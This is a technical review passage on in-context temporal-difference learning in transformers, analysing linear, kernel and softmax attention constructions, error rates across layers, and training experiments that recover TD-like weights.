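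Apart from identity blocks and zeros, each layer's weights contain only two numbers, $-\alpha_l$ in the corner of the first head's value matrix and $\gamma\alpha_l$ in the corner of the second's. The weights therefore include the step size, as they did with linear attention, but now they also include the discount factor. In the linear construction, the prompt supplied $\gamma\phi'$, which worked because an inner product with $\gamma\phi'$ is $\gamma$ times the inner product with $\phi'$. The exponential kernel doesn't have this property, so He and colleagues had to move $\gamma$ into the second head, and their weights work for only one discount factor.

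Exponential attention is also not quite softmax attention, because it doesn't divide the scores by their sum. That sum runs over the whole context and depends on the state being updated, so the weight that state A gives to B's transitions generally differs from the weight that B gives to A's. The normalised score is therefore not symmetric and, strictly speaking, not a kernel. He and colleagues understate this difference when they describe the softmax as "differing only by an additional normalization factor".

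One way to keep the kernel is to treat softmax's normalizing factor as part of the learning rate. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) does this for classification and interprets a softmax layer as taking a kernel gradient step, with a learning rate that depends on the examples in the context and the query's position relative to them.

### The constant offset

The query column has no next state, but the second head needs something to compare the context with. He and colleagues put a padding state $s_{\text{pad}}$ there. The head treats it like any other next state, and the network's answer comes out as

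$$V(s_q) - \gamma V(s_{\text{pad}}).$$

In the linear construction the corresponding entries are zeros, so their inner products are zero. But the exponential of zero is 1, so with an exponential kernel even an all-zero padding state counts as somewhat similar to every state and gets a value.

The earlier two-state example shows the size of the problem. A leads to B with a reward of 1, and B leads back to A with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, a temperature of 1 and zeros as padding, kernel TD converges to the correct values, 1.333 for A and 0.667 for B. But it also gives the padding state a value of 0.538, so the network outputs 1.064 for A and 0.398 for B, both too low by 0.269.

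He and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but give two reasons why it matters little in practice. One is that choosing between states or actions requires only relative values. This is true for comparisons within one prompt. The padding state's value depends on the transitions in the context and on the number of layers, so the offset is the same for every query state in a prompt but can differ between prompts. A fixed bias term, which they suggest as a possible repair, therefore could not remove it in general.

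Their other reason, that the offset cancels in the TD error, is only partly right. The offset appears in the estimates for both the present and the next state, but the TD error multiplies the next state's estimate by $\gamma$, so a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the offset remains. In the example, the TD error computed from the outputs is 0.134 on leaving either state, although the values inside the network are exact and both true TD errors are zero. With the group's own discount factor of 0.9, a tenth of the offset would remain.

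The error affects only the answer, because the context columns have real next states and their TD errors are therefore correct. It would be easy to measure, since a second run with the padding state as the query returns $(1-\gamma)V(s_{\text{pad}})$. He and colleagues tested their network on a synthetic two-dimensional process with known values, using 32 transitions and 30 layers. The estimates had the right shape but the wrong range, and the mean error was 0.00034 after correcting for the offset. Without that correction, a correct TD computation would look biased when this network's outputs were compared with the true values.

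### One set of weights for several domains

The title *One for All* refers to the claim that one set of weights can evaluate policies in quite different domains, provided that the policies' value functions lie in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space consists of weighted sums of the kernel's similarity scores and the limits of such sums.

This is partly true of the linear construction too, since its weights don't depend on the task either. The exponential kernel lets the network represent a much larger set of value functions. But the domains must share a discount factor, suitable step sizes and a temperature, all of which are fixed in the network in advance.

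He et al. regard the temperature as the more fundamental limitation. A task whose values change slowly from state to state needs a broad kernel, and a task with sharp local differences needs a narrow one, but the network can't adjust the temperature to the prompt. In their robot-arm experiments, four of the five domains worked with a temperature of 10 and the fifth needed 2.5.

Their condition is stricter than it has to be in principle. On a bounded set of states, the exponential kernel can approximate any continuous function, whatever its temperature. For kernels this flexible, Berthier and colleagues proved that a regularised form of TD, with averaged estimates, converges to the true value function even if that function lies outside the kernel's space. The speed of convergence depends on how well the kernel matches the value function. A transformer has a limited number of layers and of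 transitions in its prompt, so a poorly matched kernel can fail in practice even though it would converge eventually. Whether several domains can share one network therefore depends on how similar their value functions are, which can't be determined from the proof.

### Ordinary softmax attention

*Beyond Linear Attention* keeps the softmax with its normalisation. Instead of fitting it to an existing algorithm, the group defined a new one, weighted softmax TD, which updates the estimate for a state $s$ by

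$$v_{l+1}(s) = v_l(s) + \sum_{k} K(S_k, s)\, \delta_{k,l}, \qquad K(S_k, s) = \frac{\exp(\phi(S_k)^\top \phi(s))}{\sum_m \exp(\phi(S_m)^\top \phi(s))}.$$

Here $S_k$ is the state in which transition $k$ starts. The weights $K$ are positive and add up to 1, so each estimate moves by a weighted average of the TD errors. If every state is far more similar to itself than to any other, the average covers only transitions from that state. The new estimate is then the mean of the reward plus the discounted next value, as in tabular TD with a step size of 1.

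The prompt is closer to raw experience than in the other constructions. Each column holds a state's features and the reward that followed. The columns are in time order, so each transition ends in the next column's state. The last column is the query, which must be the state where the recorded experience stops. Below the reward, each column has two more entries that start at zero. One will hold the estimate for the column's own state, and the other will hold the discounted estimate for the next state.

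Each layer then uses two heads:

- The current-value head computes the TD error of every column as the reward plus the discounted next value minus the current value. It averages these errors with the softmax weights and adds the result to the current value.
- The target-value head computes the same corrections, multiplies them by $\gamma$ and moves them one column to the left, so that each column receives the correction for its next state.

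A fixed matrix, specified by hand and never changed by training, performs the shift to the left. Ordinary attention has no such matrix. The two heads are provably equivalent to a single head followed by a shift, in which each column copies the updated value from its right-hand neighbour and multiplies it by $\gamma$. The target-value head therefore only keeps two copies of the same estimate consistent, without learning or comparing anything.

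This layout has no offset, because every transition has a real next state and the answer slot holds the value with a positive sign. But the query is now part of the context, as the next state in the last transition, so replacing it with another state would change the data. Shuffling the columns would also change the data, by giving states the wrong successors.

In the two-state example, softmax changes the path TD takes. When A and B have separate features, it weights a state's own transition by 0.731 and the other state's by 0.269.

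| Layers completed | A, linear attention | B, linear attention | A, softmax | B, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.052 | 0.448 |
| Limit | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

With softmax, B's estimate changes in the first layer because B picks up part of A's TD error. So even with separate features, softmax attention violates the rule that a reward $k$ steps further on has no effect before layer $k+1$. A test based on that rule would wrongly reject this network.

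A probe for stored TD errors would also fail on this network, because it stores values in its columns and recomputes the TD errors inside each layer. The networks of Wang and colleagues and of He and colleagues store the TD errors instead.

The group checked the algebra numerically, using random prompts of 20 transitions, eight features and a discount factor of 0.9. Over 50 trials, they compared the network's answer with weighted softmax TD after each of 10 layers, and the gap stayed at the level of rounding error. The match also held when they replaced the softmax with three other similarity functions, which shows that the equivalence depends little on the softmax. Any way of weighting the TD errors gives some TD-like update, but the group needed a further assumption about how strongly each state attends to itself to address whether that update approaches the true values. Like the earlier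 check on linear attention, this one provides no evidence about training.

### Control: SARSA, actor-critic and Q-learning

The policy has been fixed so far. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Haodong Liang and Lifeng Lai returned to linear attention to let the agent improve its policy. In their SARSA layer, as in the chain-of-thought construction, the last column holds the learner's weights and the attention scores are the TD errors. After each update, the agent collects more experience with the new weights and runs the layer again.

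Actor-critic uses the same scores for two updates. It has a critic, which estimates state values with weights $w$, and an actor, which chooses actions with a separate set of weights $\lambda$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\, \phi(s_i), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_i \gamma^i \delta_i\, g_i.$$

When an outcome is better than expected, the update moves $\lambda$ in the direction $g_i$, which makes the chosen action more likely in future. One head is enough because the TD error $\delta_i$ appears in both formulas. The head's value matrix copies the state features into the critic's slot and the $g_i$ into the actor's slot.

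But the layer takes $g_i$ from the prompt rather than computing it. When Liang and Lai replaced $g_i$ with the plain features of the chosen action, the trained network's average return levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.39 for both the original prompt and actor-critic. Tripling the training from 5,000 to 15,000 tasks made almost no difference. Computing $g_i$ requires the features of all the actions the agent could have taken, and the altered prompt contained only those of the chosen action. The critic's half of the update was still exactly correct.

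Liang and Lai trained the layer by computing the correct SARSA or actor-critic update on each stretch of experience and penalising the network for deviating from it. The tasks were random, with nine states and four actions. In the layer's counterparts of $P$ and $Q$, the blocks that the construction uses started from small random numbers and the rest from zero. Liang and Lai then measured the cosine similarity between the trained and hand-written blocks, which ignores their overall scale. For SARSA, the similarity was 0.41 for one block and 0.86 for the other after 100 tasks, and rose to 1.000 for both after 5,000.

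The trained SARSA network also worked on a task unlike any in training, a small grid with a cliff in the middle and a discount factor of 1 instead of 0.5. It took 4.56 steps on average to reach the goal, the same as the SARSA algorithm. The best possible policy takes 4.50 steps on average, and random moves take 52.84.

This is a very close match, but the training made it likely. The training data included the correct result of the update at every step, and the network's single layer had exactly the form needed to produce it. The accompanying proof also guarantees convergence only from a starting point near the solution. So the experiment shows that gradient descent can find these weights when the target is the update itself, but it gives little reason to expect them in a network trained only to predict values.

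Replacing the linear attention shows how much the architecture contributes. With the same teacher and the same 5,000 tasks, Liang and Lai obtained these returns:

| Attention | Average return |
|---|---|
| Linear, one head | 0.404 |
| ReLU, one head | 0.219 |
| ReLU, two heads | 0.402 |
| Softmax, one head | 0.110 |
| Softmax, two heads | 0.136 |
| SARSA itself | 0.403 |

ReLU sets negative scores to zero, but two ReLU heads can restore the linear score because $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$. Softmax has no equivalent exact fix. This is compatible with *Beyond Linear Attention* because the two designs use attention scores differently. In Liang and Lai's layer, the score has to be a TD error, which can be negative and of any size, but softmax turns all scores into positive fractions. Weighted softmax TD can work with positive fractions because its scores are similarities, and the TD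 error is in the content they weight. A softmax transformer that runs TD is therefore more likely to use similarities as scores.

*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* uses the softmax in a third way. In its Q-learning network, a softmax layer computes a weighted average over next actions in place of the maximum, and a linear layer then performs the update. At the temperature of 0.2 used in most of its experiments, an action whose value is 1 below the best gets less than one percent of the best action's weight. This network, too, was trained with the update itself as the target.

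### What the designers still supply by hand

All these networks receive help that a transformer in ordinary use doesn't get. The amount and kind vary:

| Construction | What the prompt supplies | What the architecture fixes |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | State, next state and reward in one column; a padding state | All attention weights, including the discount factor; training adjusts only the size of the corrections |
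| *Beyond Linear Attention* | States and rewards in time order; two empty value entries per column | The shift to the left |
| Liang and Lai | Features of both steps, the reward and the current weights; for actor-critic also $g_i$ | Zeros in the blocks the construction doesn't need, at the start of training |
| *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* | Features of every possible next action; the current weights, repeated for each transition | A mask that lets each transition see only its own next actions |

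None of the constructions includes the feed-forward block or the layer normalisation of a standard transformer. The feed-forward block is harmless for a proof of existence, because setting its output weights to zero switches it off. Layer normalisation is a more serious problem because it rescales each column by that column's own mean and spread, so TD errors and features would no longer be comparable across columns. A network might learn to compensate, but these proofs don't show how.

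The constructions for policy evaluation also depend on the direction of attention. They need every context column to receive corrections from all the others, including later ones, but in GPT-style language models each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Under that restriction, each column would be updated using only the transitions up to its own position, and the columns would no longer share one value function. Liang and Lai's layer avoids this problem for a single update, because only its last column has to change.

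Finally, all of these networks take as input numbers in fixed positions. A language model that reads about past attempts and rewards in a prompt would first have to find the states, match each with its reward and successor, and arrange them in a similar way. Earlier layers might do this, but the theory does not describe them.

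## How fast the error should fall with depth

If each layer of a transformer performs one TD step, the prompt and the step size determine the error after every layer. Many networks become more accurate with depth, so a falling error is weak evidence for TD. The TD hypothesis also makes a much more specific prediction about how fast the error falls and how that rate changes with the prompt.

### Two errors with two speeds

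In the two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5, the correct values are 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B. Both estimates start at zero, so the errors are 4/3 and 2/3. Their average is 1, and each error is 1/3 away from it. With step size $\alpha$, a layer of linear attention multiplies the average error by $1 - \alpha/4$ and each error's distance from the average by $1 - 3\alpha/4$.

The speeds differ because of bootstrapping. If both estimates are too low by the same amount, each state's target is also too low, and its TD error is only half the true error. If A's estimate is too low and B's is too high by the same amount, A's target is too high, and A's TD error is one and a half times the true error.

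At step size 1 the two factors are 0.75 and 0.25. After $l$ layers A's error is therefore $0.75^l + \tfrac13 \cdot 0.25^l$, and B's is $0.75^l - \tfrac13 \cdot 0.25^l$:

| Layers completed | Error for A | Ratio to previous layer | Error for B | Ratio to previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | | 0.667 | |
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.63 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.70 | 0.542 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 0.73 | 0.417 | 0.77 |
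| 4 | 0.318 | 0.74 | 0.315 | 0.76 |

Both ratios approach 0.75, one from below and the other from above. On a logarithmic scale, the error curve becomes a straight line after the first few layers. A squared measure such as the MSVE is eventually multiplied by $0.75^2$, or about 0.56, at each layer.

The fastest step size is 2, which multiplies the average error by ½ and the other component by −½ at each layer. With a smaller step the average error would shrink more slowly, and with a larger one the other component would. Because one factor is negative, A's and B's errors each fall only at every second layer. A's error runs 4/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/12, 1/12, while B's runs 2/3, 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/24. Someone who looked only at A's estimate would wrongly conclude that every second layer does nothing.

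At a step size of 8/3, the factor for the distance from the average reaches −1, and A's estimate ends up alternating between 1 and 5/3. Above 8/3, the estimates diverge, as they did at step size 3.

### What sets the rate

The same calculation works for any context. Let $\hat w$ be the weights at which batch TD comes to rest on the given transitions, and let $\hat A$ again be the average of $\phi_j(\phi_j - \gamma\phi_j')^\top$. Then

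$$w_{l+1} - \hat w = (I - \alpha \hat A)(w_l - \hat w).$$

Each layer multiplies the error component along an eigenvector of $\hat A$ by $1 - \alpha\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. In the example the eigenvalues are 0.25 and 0.75. The error converges to zero from any starting point only if all these factors have magnitude below 1. If the eigenvalues are real and positive, this means the step size $\alpha$ must be below $2/\lambda_{\max}$. Since $\hat A$ is generally not symmetric, its eigenvalues can also be complex, and the error then oscillates as it shrinks.

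The discount factor has a large effect. With a general $\gamma$, the two-state example has eigenvalues $(1-\gamma)/2$ and $(1+\gamma)/2$:

| Discount factor | Slowest factor at step size 1 | Slowest factor at step size 2 | Layers for a tenfold reduction at step size 2 | Estimates diverge above step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | about 3 | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | about 22 | 2.11 |
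| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.99 | about 229 | 2.01 |

For discount factors near 1, the step size that reduces the error fastest is almost at the stability limit. A network trained for speed at $\gamma = 0.5$ that learned a step size of 2.2 would diverge at $\gamma = 0.9$.

The mix of transitions also affects how fast the error falls. Suppose nine of the ten transitions in the context leave A and one leaves B. With a discount factor of 0.5, TD still converges to the correct values, but at step size 1 the slowest factor rises from 0.75 to 0.93 because only a tenth of the transitions update B's estimate. If a state has its own feature and never appears in the context as a starting state, its estimate stays at zero however many layers there are.

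Features can change which component of the error shrinks more slowly. If A and B have feature vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.8, each correction for one state also moves the other. Each layer then multiplies the average error by 0.55, so it shrinks faster than before, but multiplies each state's distance from that average by 0.85, which makes this the slower component. Doubling the length of every feature vector quadruples $\hat A$. In the original example, this changes the factors at step size 1 to 0 and −2, so a network that previously worked well diverges.

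These dependencies make good tests. In the linear construction, the prompt supplies the discount factor, so a researcher can raise it without changing the weights and check whether convergence slows by the predicted amount. We would not expect this slowdown in a network that solved the equations for $\hat w$ directly.

The error should follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale only if every layer uses the same step size. If the layers have their own weights, the curve can look quite different. In the two-state example, two layers with step sizes of 4 and 4/3 give estimates of (2, 0) after the first layer and exactly (4/3, 2/3) after the second. The first step size is well above the stability limit, but the second layer removes the component that the first enlarged. This works because the step sizes are the reciprocals of the two eigenvalues, so the same weights would fail on many other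 prompts. Still, an error that rises at one layer, or a single layer with a very large step size, doesn't rule out TD in such a network.

The error curve also depends on the target. All these rates describe the distance from $\hat w$, the resting point for this particular context. The distance from the true values generally levels off above zero, because transition frequencies in a finite sample usually differ from the true probabilities. It can also fall and then rise. For example, if a state's true value is 1 but the sample puts its resting point at 1.2, an estimate that climbs from zero will get closer to the true value until it reaches 1, then move away from it. Measuring the error against $\hat w$ avoids both complications.

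### The depth theorem for linear attention

In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues proved that the output of the linear construction converges to the true value of the query state as the number of layers goes to infinity. The theorem makes three assumptions about the prompt:

- Every state has its own feature.
- The context lists every state exactly once, with its exact reward.
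- In place of an observed next state, each column contains the average of the next states' features, weighted by their true probabilities.

Under these assumptions, a layer with the hand-written weights simplifies to

$$w_{l+1} = r + \gamma P w_l,$$

where $r$ lists the rewards and $P$ the transition probabilities. As in Zhao and colleagues' variant of batch TD, the estimate after $L$ layers ignores every reward after the next $L$ steps. The largest error is therefore at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest true value. The expected TD error that remains is exactly the discounted reward that arrives $L$ steps later.

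For $\gamma = 0.9$, the error bound is 59 percent of the largest value after 5 layers, 35 percent after 10, 4 percent after 30 and 0.2 percent after 60. Wang and colleagues used 30 layers in their main experiments.

In the proof, the error for a state is $\gamma^L$ times the average value of the states the process may have reached $L$ steps later. If the starting state gradually stops affecting where the process is, this average approaches the same value for every starting state. Deep in the network, the estimates should therefore be off by nearly the same amount for every state, and the differences between states should become accurate at earlier layers than the overall level does.

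The theorem assumes that the prompt contains the true transition probabilities, which removes most of the difficulty of learning from experience. Nothing has to be estimated, so the theorem is about computing values from a known model. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that such a prompt "can hardly hold in practice".

The step size also depends on the assumptions. The theorem's weights sum over the columns with a step size of 1, which is safe when every state appears once. For two states, this equals a step size of 2 with averaging, the fastest choice in the example. But if the context lists each of the two transitions twice, the factors become 0 and −2, and the estimates diverge. Wang and colleagues tested their trained networks on trajectories of up to 100 transitions through five states, and the error fell as the trajectories got longer. A summed update with a step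 size near 1 would have diverged in those tests, so the effective steps must have been much smaller.

He and colleagues divide by the context length to stabilise the training of their kernel network, and treat $\alpha$ as a learned parameter.

### One TD step per generated column

Xie and colleagues replaced the known model with a single sampled trajectory and allowed general features. In their chain-of-thought network, the number of generated columns takes the place of depth.

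This makes the learning curve visible. After $k$ steps the prompt contains $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_k$ in order, and a tester can compare each with batch TD on the same transitions without having to decide how to read a value from a hidden layer. Each column gives estimates for all states, whereas the answer slot in the layered network gives only the query state's estimate. With the hand-written weights, the layer ignores every weight vector except the latest, so the next step uses the column that was just written. A tester could overwrite that column with an arbitrary vector and check whether the network makes the correct TD step from there.

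The convergence theorem measures how far $w$ is from satisfying the fixed-point equation $Aw = b$, using the mean squared projected Bellman error:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \left\| \Sigma^{-1/2} (Aw - b) \right\|^2, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(S)\phi(S)^\top\right].$$

With high probability over the sampled trajectory, and provided that it is long enough,

$$\mathcal{L}(w_k) \le c\left[\left(1 - \tfrac{\alpha\mu}{2}\right)^k \mathcal{L}(w_0) + \varepsilon^2\right].$$

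Here $c$ is a constant and $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $(A + A^\top)/2$. The error bound falls geometrically until it reaches a floor $\varepsilon^2$, which is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to the number of features divided by the number of transitions. After that, generating more columns doesn't lower the bound, but using a longer trajectory does.

Xie and colleagues also proved that $\mu$ is at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. The guarantee is therefore weaker when the discount factor is near 1 or when features nearly duplicate each other, as in the two-state calculations.

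$\mathcal{L}$ is zero at the TD fixed point, which can differ from the true values. The group's training tasks have ten states, random rewards and only three features, so the value estimates will usually have some additional error even after $\mathcal{L}$ reaches its floor.

The theorem requires a step size of at most $\mu/\|A\|^2$, which is stricter than stability requires. In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.5$, this bound is 4/9, a sixth of the actual stability limit. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it is about 0.055, and at that step size even the version of the argument without sampling error guarantees only a 0.3 percent fall in squared error per step. At a step size of 2, the squared error actually falls by 19 percent per step. The theorem is therefore a good guide to the shape of the error curve but a poor guide to how fast the error falls. A trained network may still be stable with a step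 size larger than the theorem allows.

### What the softmax theorem requires

For ordinary softmax attention, *Beyond Linear Attention* proves a similar bound on the largest error over all states:

$$\|v_L - v\|_\infty \le (1-c)^L\, \|v_0 - v\|_\infty + c'\sqrt{\frac{\log(c''/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for a long enough context of $n$ transitions, where $c'$ and $c''$ are constants. The first term shrinks geometrically with the number of layers $L$. The second term is a floor that depends on the context length, and halving this floor takes roughly four times as much data.

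The number $c$ comes from a condition on attention. Let $m$ be the share of its attention that a state gives to transitions starting from that state. One layer reduces the state's own error to a fraction $1-m$. The rest of its attention, also $1-m$, goes to other states' transitions, whose errors may push the estimate the wrong way. The errors in the next states' estimates add up to $\gamma$ more. In the worst case the new error is therefore

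$$2(1-m) + \gamma$$

times the largest old one. This is below 1 only if $m$ is greater than $(1+\gamma)/2$. The theorem requires every state to exceed this threshold by at least $c$, measured with a context in which states appear as often as the process visits them in the long run. Since $m$ cannot be more than 1, $c$ has to be smaller than $(1-\gamma)/2$.

| Discount factor | Attention each state must give itself | Best possible guaranteed factor per layer | Initial error left by the bound after 15 layers |
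|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 75% | 0.75 | 1% |
| 0.9 | over 95% | 0.95 | 46% |
| 0.99 | over 99.5% | 0.995 | 93% |

The bound can approach these limits but not reach them. For $\gamma = 0.9$, it therefore guarantees at best that 15 layers remove little more than half of the initial error, before the floor is added. The guarantee is weak partly because the proof sets aside half of the margin $c$ to allow for sampling error. With perfect self-attention, the worst-case factor per layer would be 0.9, which would leave 21 percent of the initial error after 15 layers.

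The condition is sufficient for convergence, but not necessary. In the two-state example with softmax attention, each state gives itself 73.1 percent of its attention, just short of the required 75 percent. The errors still converge to zero, because each layer multiplies the average error by 0.5 and the distance from that average by 0.31. The worst case in the proof, in which all the errors combine in the most harmful way, doesn't occur here. Some self-attention is still necessary, because if both states split their attention equally, they always receive the same correction and the network never learns that their values differ.

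Adding layers doesn't help a network meet the condition, and in many cases training doesn't either. The attention score is a linear function of the features of the state that receives attention. Suppose three states have a single feature with values 1, 2 and 3. The middle state's score is 4 with itself but 6 with the third state. Multiplying all scores by a larger number widens this gap, and reversing their sign gives the first state the highest score. No choice of attention weights lets the middle state attend mainly to itself, unless it is far more common than its neighbours. In higher dimensions, the same is true for any state whose features are a weighted average of other states' features.

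The paper's training tasks have 64 states, each described by four random numbers between −1 and 1. Some of these points will almost always lie in the middle of the others, so for $\gamma = 0.9$ the condition fails in practically every task. One-hot features, which give each state its own entry, avoid this problem if the vectors have a large enough norm. With 64 equally common states, a state's score with itself has to exceed its other scores by about 7.1 to get 95 percent of the attention weight.

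The theorem also assumes that the context visits every state, but the training runs used contexts of 10 transitions, which can start in at most 10 of the 64 states. The networks had only three layers, so even if every assumption held, the theorem could guarantee no more than a 14 percent reduction in the initial error.

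## Training experiments: do the predicted weights appear?

The convergence theorems start from hand-written weights. Wang and colleagues tested whether training finds such weights when it rewards only good value estimates.

### Training on value estimates alone

Their method, multi-task TD, draws a random policy evaluation task, generates one long trajectory from it and slides a window along the trajectory. The transitions inside the window form the context of a prompt $Z$, and a state just after the window is the query. Moving everything one step forward gives another prompt $Z'$, whose query is the next state. The network estimates both values, and training changes its weights $\theta$ by

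$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(R + \gamma\,\text{TF}(Z';\theta) - \text{TF}(Z;\theta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \text{TF}(Z;\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the training step size and $R$ is the reward between the two query states. This is ordinary TD with a transformer in place of the weighted sum of features. After a few hundred updates, a new task replaces the old one.

The formula does not refer to the layers. Training never supplies a TD error for a context transition, an updated $w$ or even a true value, so the network could use any method that produces good estimates. It does need to use the context, however. In most of the experiments the rewards are random, symmetric around zero and unrelated to the features, so a network that ignored the context could do no better than always output 0.

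The setup still makes TD somewhat easier to learn. The prompt puts each state next to its discounted successor and its reward, and a linear attention layer can only add up products of these numbers. Training can therefore produce only a fairly small set of updates, and the experiments test whether it produces TD's.

### Boyan's chain

Multi-task TD requires many tasks. Wang and colleagues generated them from Boyan's chain, a standard test problem from 1999 whose states are arranged in a row. The process moves one or two states ahead at each step until it reaches the last state, then jumps to a random state, so this version never ends. For each task, they drew new transition probabilities, rewards and features, with the rewards and features uniform between −1 and 1.

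The main experiment used 10 states, four features, a discount factor of 0.9 and contexts of 30 transitions. With so few features, even a perfect run of TD would usually leave some error.

The network had three linear attention layers that shared one $P$ and one $Q$. These matrices contain 162 numbers, all trained from small random values. Only nine of these numbers are nonzero in the hand-written TD weights. Training took about 1.3 million updates, with about 320 on each of 4,000 tasks, and ran for about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. The group repeated the training with 30 random seeds.

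### The learned matrices

The predicted pattern appeared. $P$ ended up with one large entry in its bottom-right corner. $Q$ had a negative diagonal in its upper-left block and a positive diagonal in the block next to it, and the other entries of both matrices stayed close to zero.

Before plotting the matrices, Wang and colleagues divided each by its largest absolute entry and flipped both signs where necessary. This is legitimate because only the product of $P$ and $Q$ matters. However, it removes the step size, so the plots show the shape of the update but not its size.

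After rescaling, no entry can exceed 1 in absolute value. The sum of the four diagonal entries in the upper-left block approached −4, so all four must have been close to −1. The same reasoning applies to the positive block, whose sum approached 4. The plotted matrices are averages over the 30 seeds, so stray entries whose signs differ from run to run could cancel out. But the group also tracked the average absolute value of the remaining entries, which rules out such cancellation, and it stayed near zero too.

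This pattern rules out the closest alternatives. A network that only fitted the immediate rewards would lack the positive block, and one that ran residual gradient would have two more diagonal blocks below. The relative size of the blocks shows which discount factor the network uses. If the positive block were half as large as the negative one, the network would be running TD with half the discount factor in the prompt. Blocks of nearly equal size mean that it uses roughly the prompt's discount factor.

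With one layer, training instead led to the simpler weights that lack the positive block. The theory predicts this result, but part of it is automatic, because only 45 of the 162 numbers can affect a one-layer network's output. The positive block is not among them, so building it up cannot improve the value estimates. With two or four layers the block appeared, and the match with the full TD weights improved as the number of layers grew. The block therefore appeared only when a later layer could use the updated TD errors, which is hard to explain unless the network benefits from bootstrapping.

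### Other tasks, more layers and a different target

CartPole is a standard control problem in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. Wang and colleagues varied the masses, pole length, gravity, force of each push and time step. The policy pushed right with a fixed random probability. They trained the same kind of three-layer network on 10,000 such tasks with contexts of 250 transitions, and the TD pattern appeared again, with some noise.

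The tasks only partly resemble CartPole, because the group replaced the usual reward for keeping the pole up with random rewards, and the usual state description with four random features. The experiment adds more complicated dynamics, but it leaves open whether TD would appear with natural features, which are often correlated and on different scales.

In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues trained networks that applied one layer 30 times, using prompts in the idealised form that their depth theorem assumes. After 20,000 tasks, the weights averaged over 20 runs matched the TD pattern with mild noise.

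They also trained the network with multi-task Monte Carlo, which compares its answer with the discounted rewards collected over the next 200 steps, so the outer training no longer bootstraps. The weights again formed the TD pattern, and the noise looked similar. This control is important because the TD inside the network could otherwise have been an imprint of the TD used to train it. Training for good value estimates seems to be enough to produce the pattern, at least when the prompts contain the exact transition probabilities.

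Xie and colleagues also found the predicted weights in their chain-of-thought network. They applied one layer 16 times per prompt and trained it on 5,000 tasks from Boyan's chain, with every weight entry free to change. Over 10 seeds, only the blocks used in their construction grew, while the other entries stayed small. This construction looks quite different from the original one because its attention scores are TD errors rather than similarities between states. Training produced each construction from the prompt format that suits it, so the format strongly influences which version of TD emerges.

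### Comparing outputs with TD

Wang and colleagues also compared the trained networks' value estimates with those of batch TD, using three measures adapted from the work on regression. For a given context, let $v_{\text{TF}}$ be the network's estimates and $v_{\text{TD}}$ those of batch TD after as many steps as the network has layers.

- Value difference is the squared gap between $v_{\text{TF}}$ and $v_{\text{TD}}$, averaged over states in proportion to how often each occurs.
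- Implicit weight similarity starts by finding the weighted sum of features that best fits $v_{\text{TF}}$. It is the cosine between the weights of this sum and TD's weights $w$, so it equals 1 if they point in the same direction.
- Sensitivity similarity asks how each estimate changes when the query's features change slightly. It is the cosine between the two gradients with respect to those features, again averaged over states.

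Batch TD needs a step size. To choose one, the researchers took the hand-written weights, trained only their step size by multi-task TD, and used the result. The value difference therefore also measures how much the answers would change if one removed all the stray entries from the trained matrices and readjusted the step size.

For linear networks with shared weights and one to four layers, the value difference approached zero during training, and both similarities ended near 1. The same happened in a larger run with 20 states, eight features and 60 transitions. Networks with separate weights for each layer also came close to TD within a few hundred tasks, although their weights differed from layer to layer.

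These measures compare final outputs only, and the two cosines are quite forgiving. In the two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5 and a step size of 1, three layers of TD give estimates of 0.906 for A and 0.25 for B. Other methods would score as follows:

| Method | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Either similarity with TD | Value difference from TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0.98 | 0.178 |
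| Three steps of residual gradient | 0.664 | −0.004 | 0.96 | 0.062 |
| Three steps of regression on immediate rewards | 0.875 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.032 |

All of the rivals have similarities above 0.95, including a regression that ignores the next state completely. The value difference separates them better, but we can't call it small without knowing how large it would be for each rival. The rivals may well score lower on random tasks with four features than they do here, but a cosine near 1 is still weak evidence without their scores for comparison. This hardly matters for the linear networks with shared weights, because their matrices already exclude these rivals. The argument for softmax networks depends much more on these measures.

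Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer softmax network with the same prompt and compared it with ordinary linear TD. The value difference stayed small and the implicit weight similarity rose, but the sensitivity similarity fell. They had expected the drop because a softmax network's estimate, unlike linear TD's, generally isn't a weighted sum of the query's features.

To test their explanation, the group switched to tasks whose true values are weighted sums of the features. On these tasks a good estimate has to be nearly linear in the query's features, and the sensitivity similarity rose. But it would rise for any accurate method, since all of them would approximate the same linear function. The result supports the group's explanation of the fall in similarity but doesn't show that the network runs TD.

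Linear TD is also an odd algorithm to compare this network with. The known softmax constructions use either an extra head or a built-in shift between columns, and this network had neither, so there is no proof that it can run TD exactly. Even if the network doesn't match linear TD, it may still run a related algorithm.

### When TD does not appear

The training tasks have to vary enough for in-context TD to appear. When Wang and colleagues kept either the transition dynamics or the features the same in every task, they did not observe it. They report this in one sentence and don't describe what the networks learned instead.

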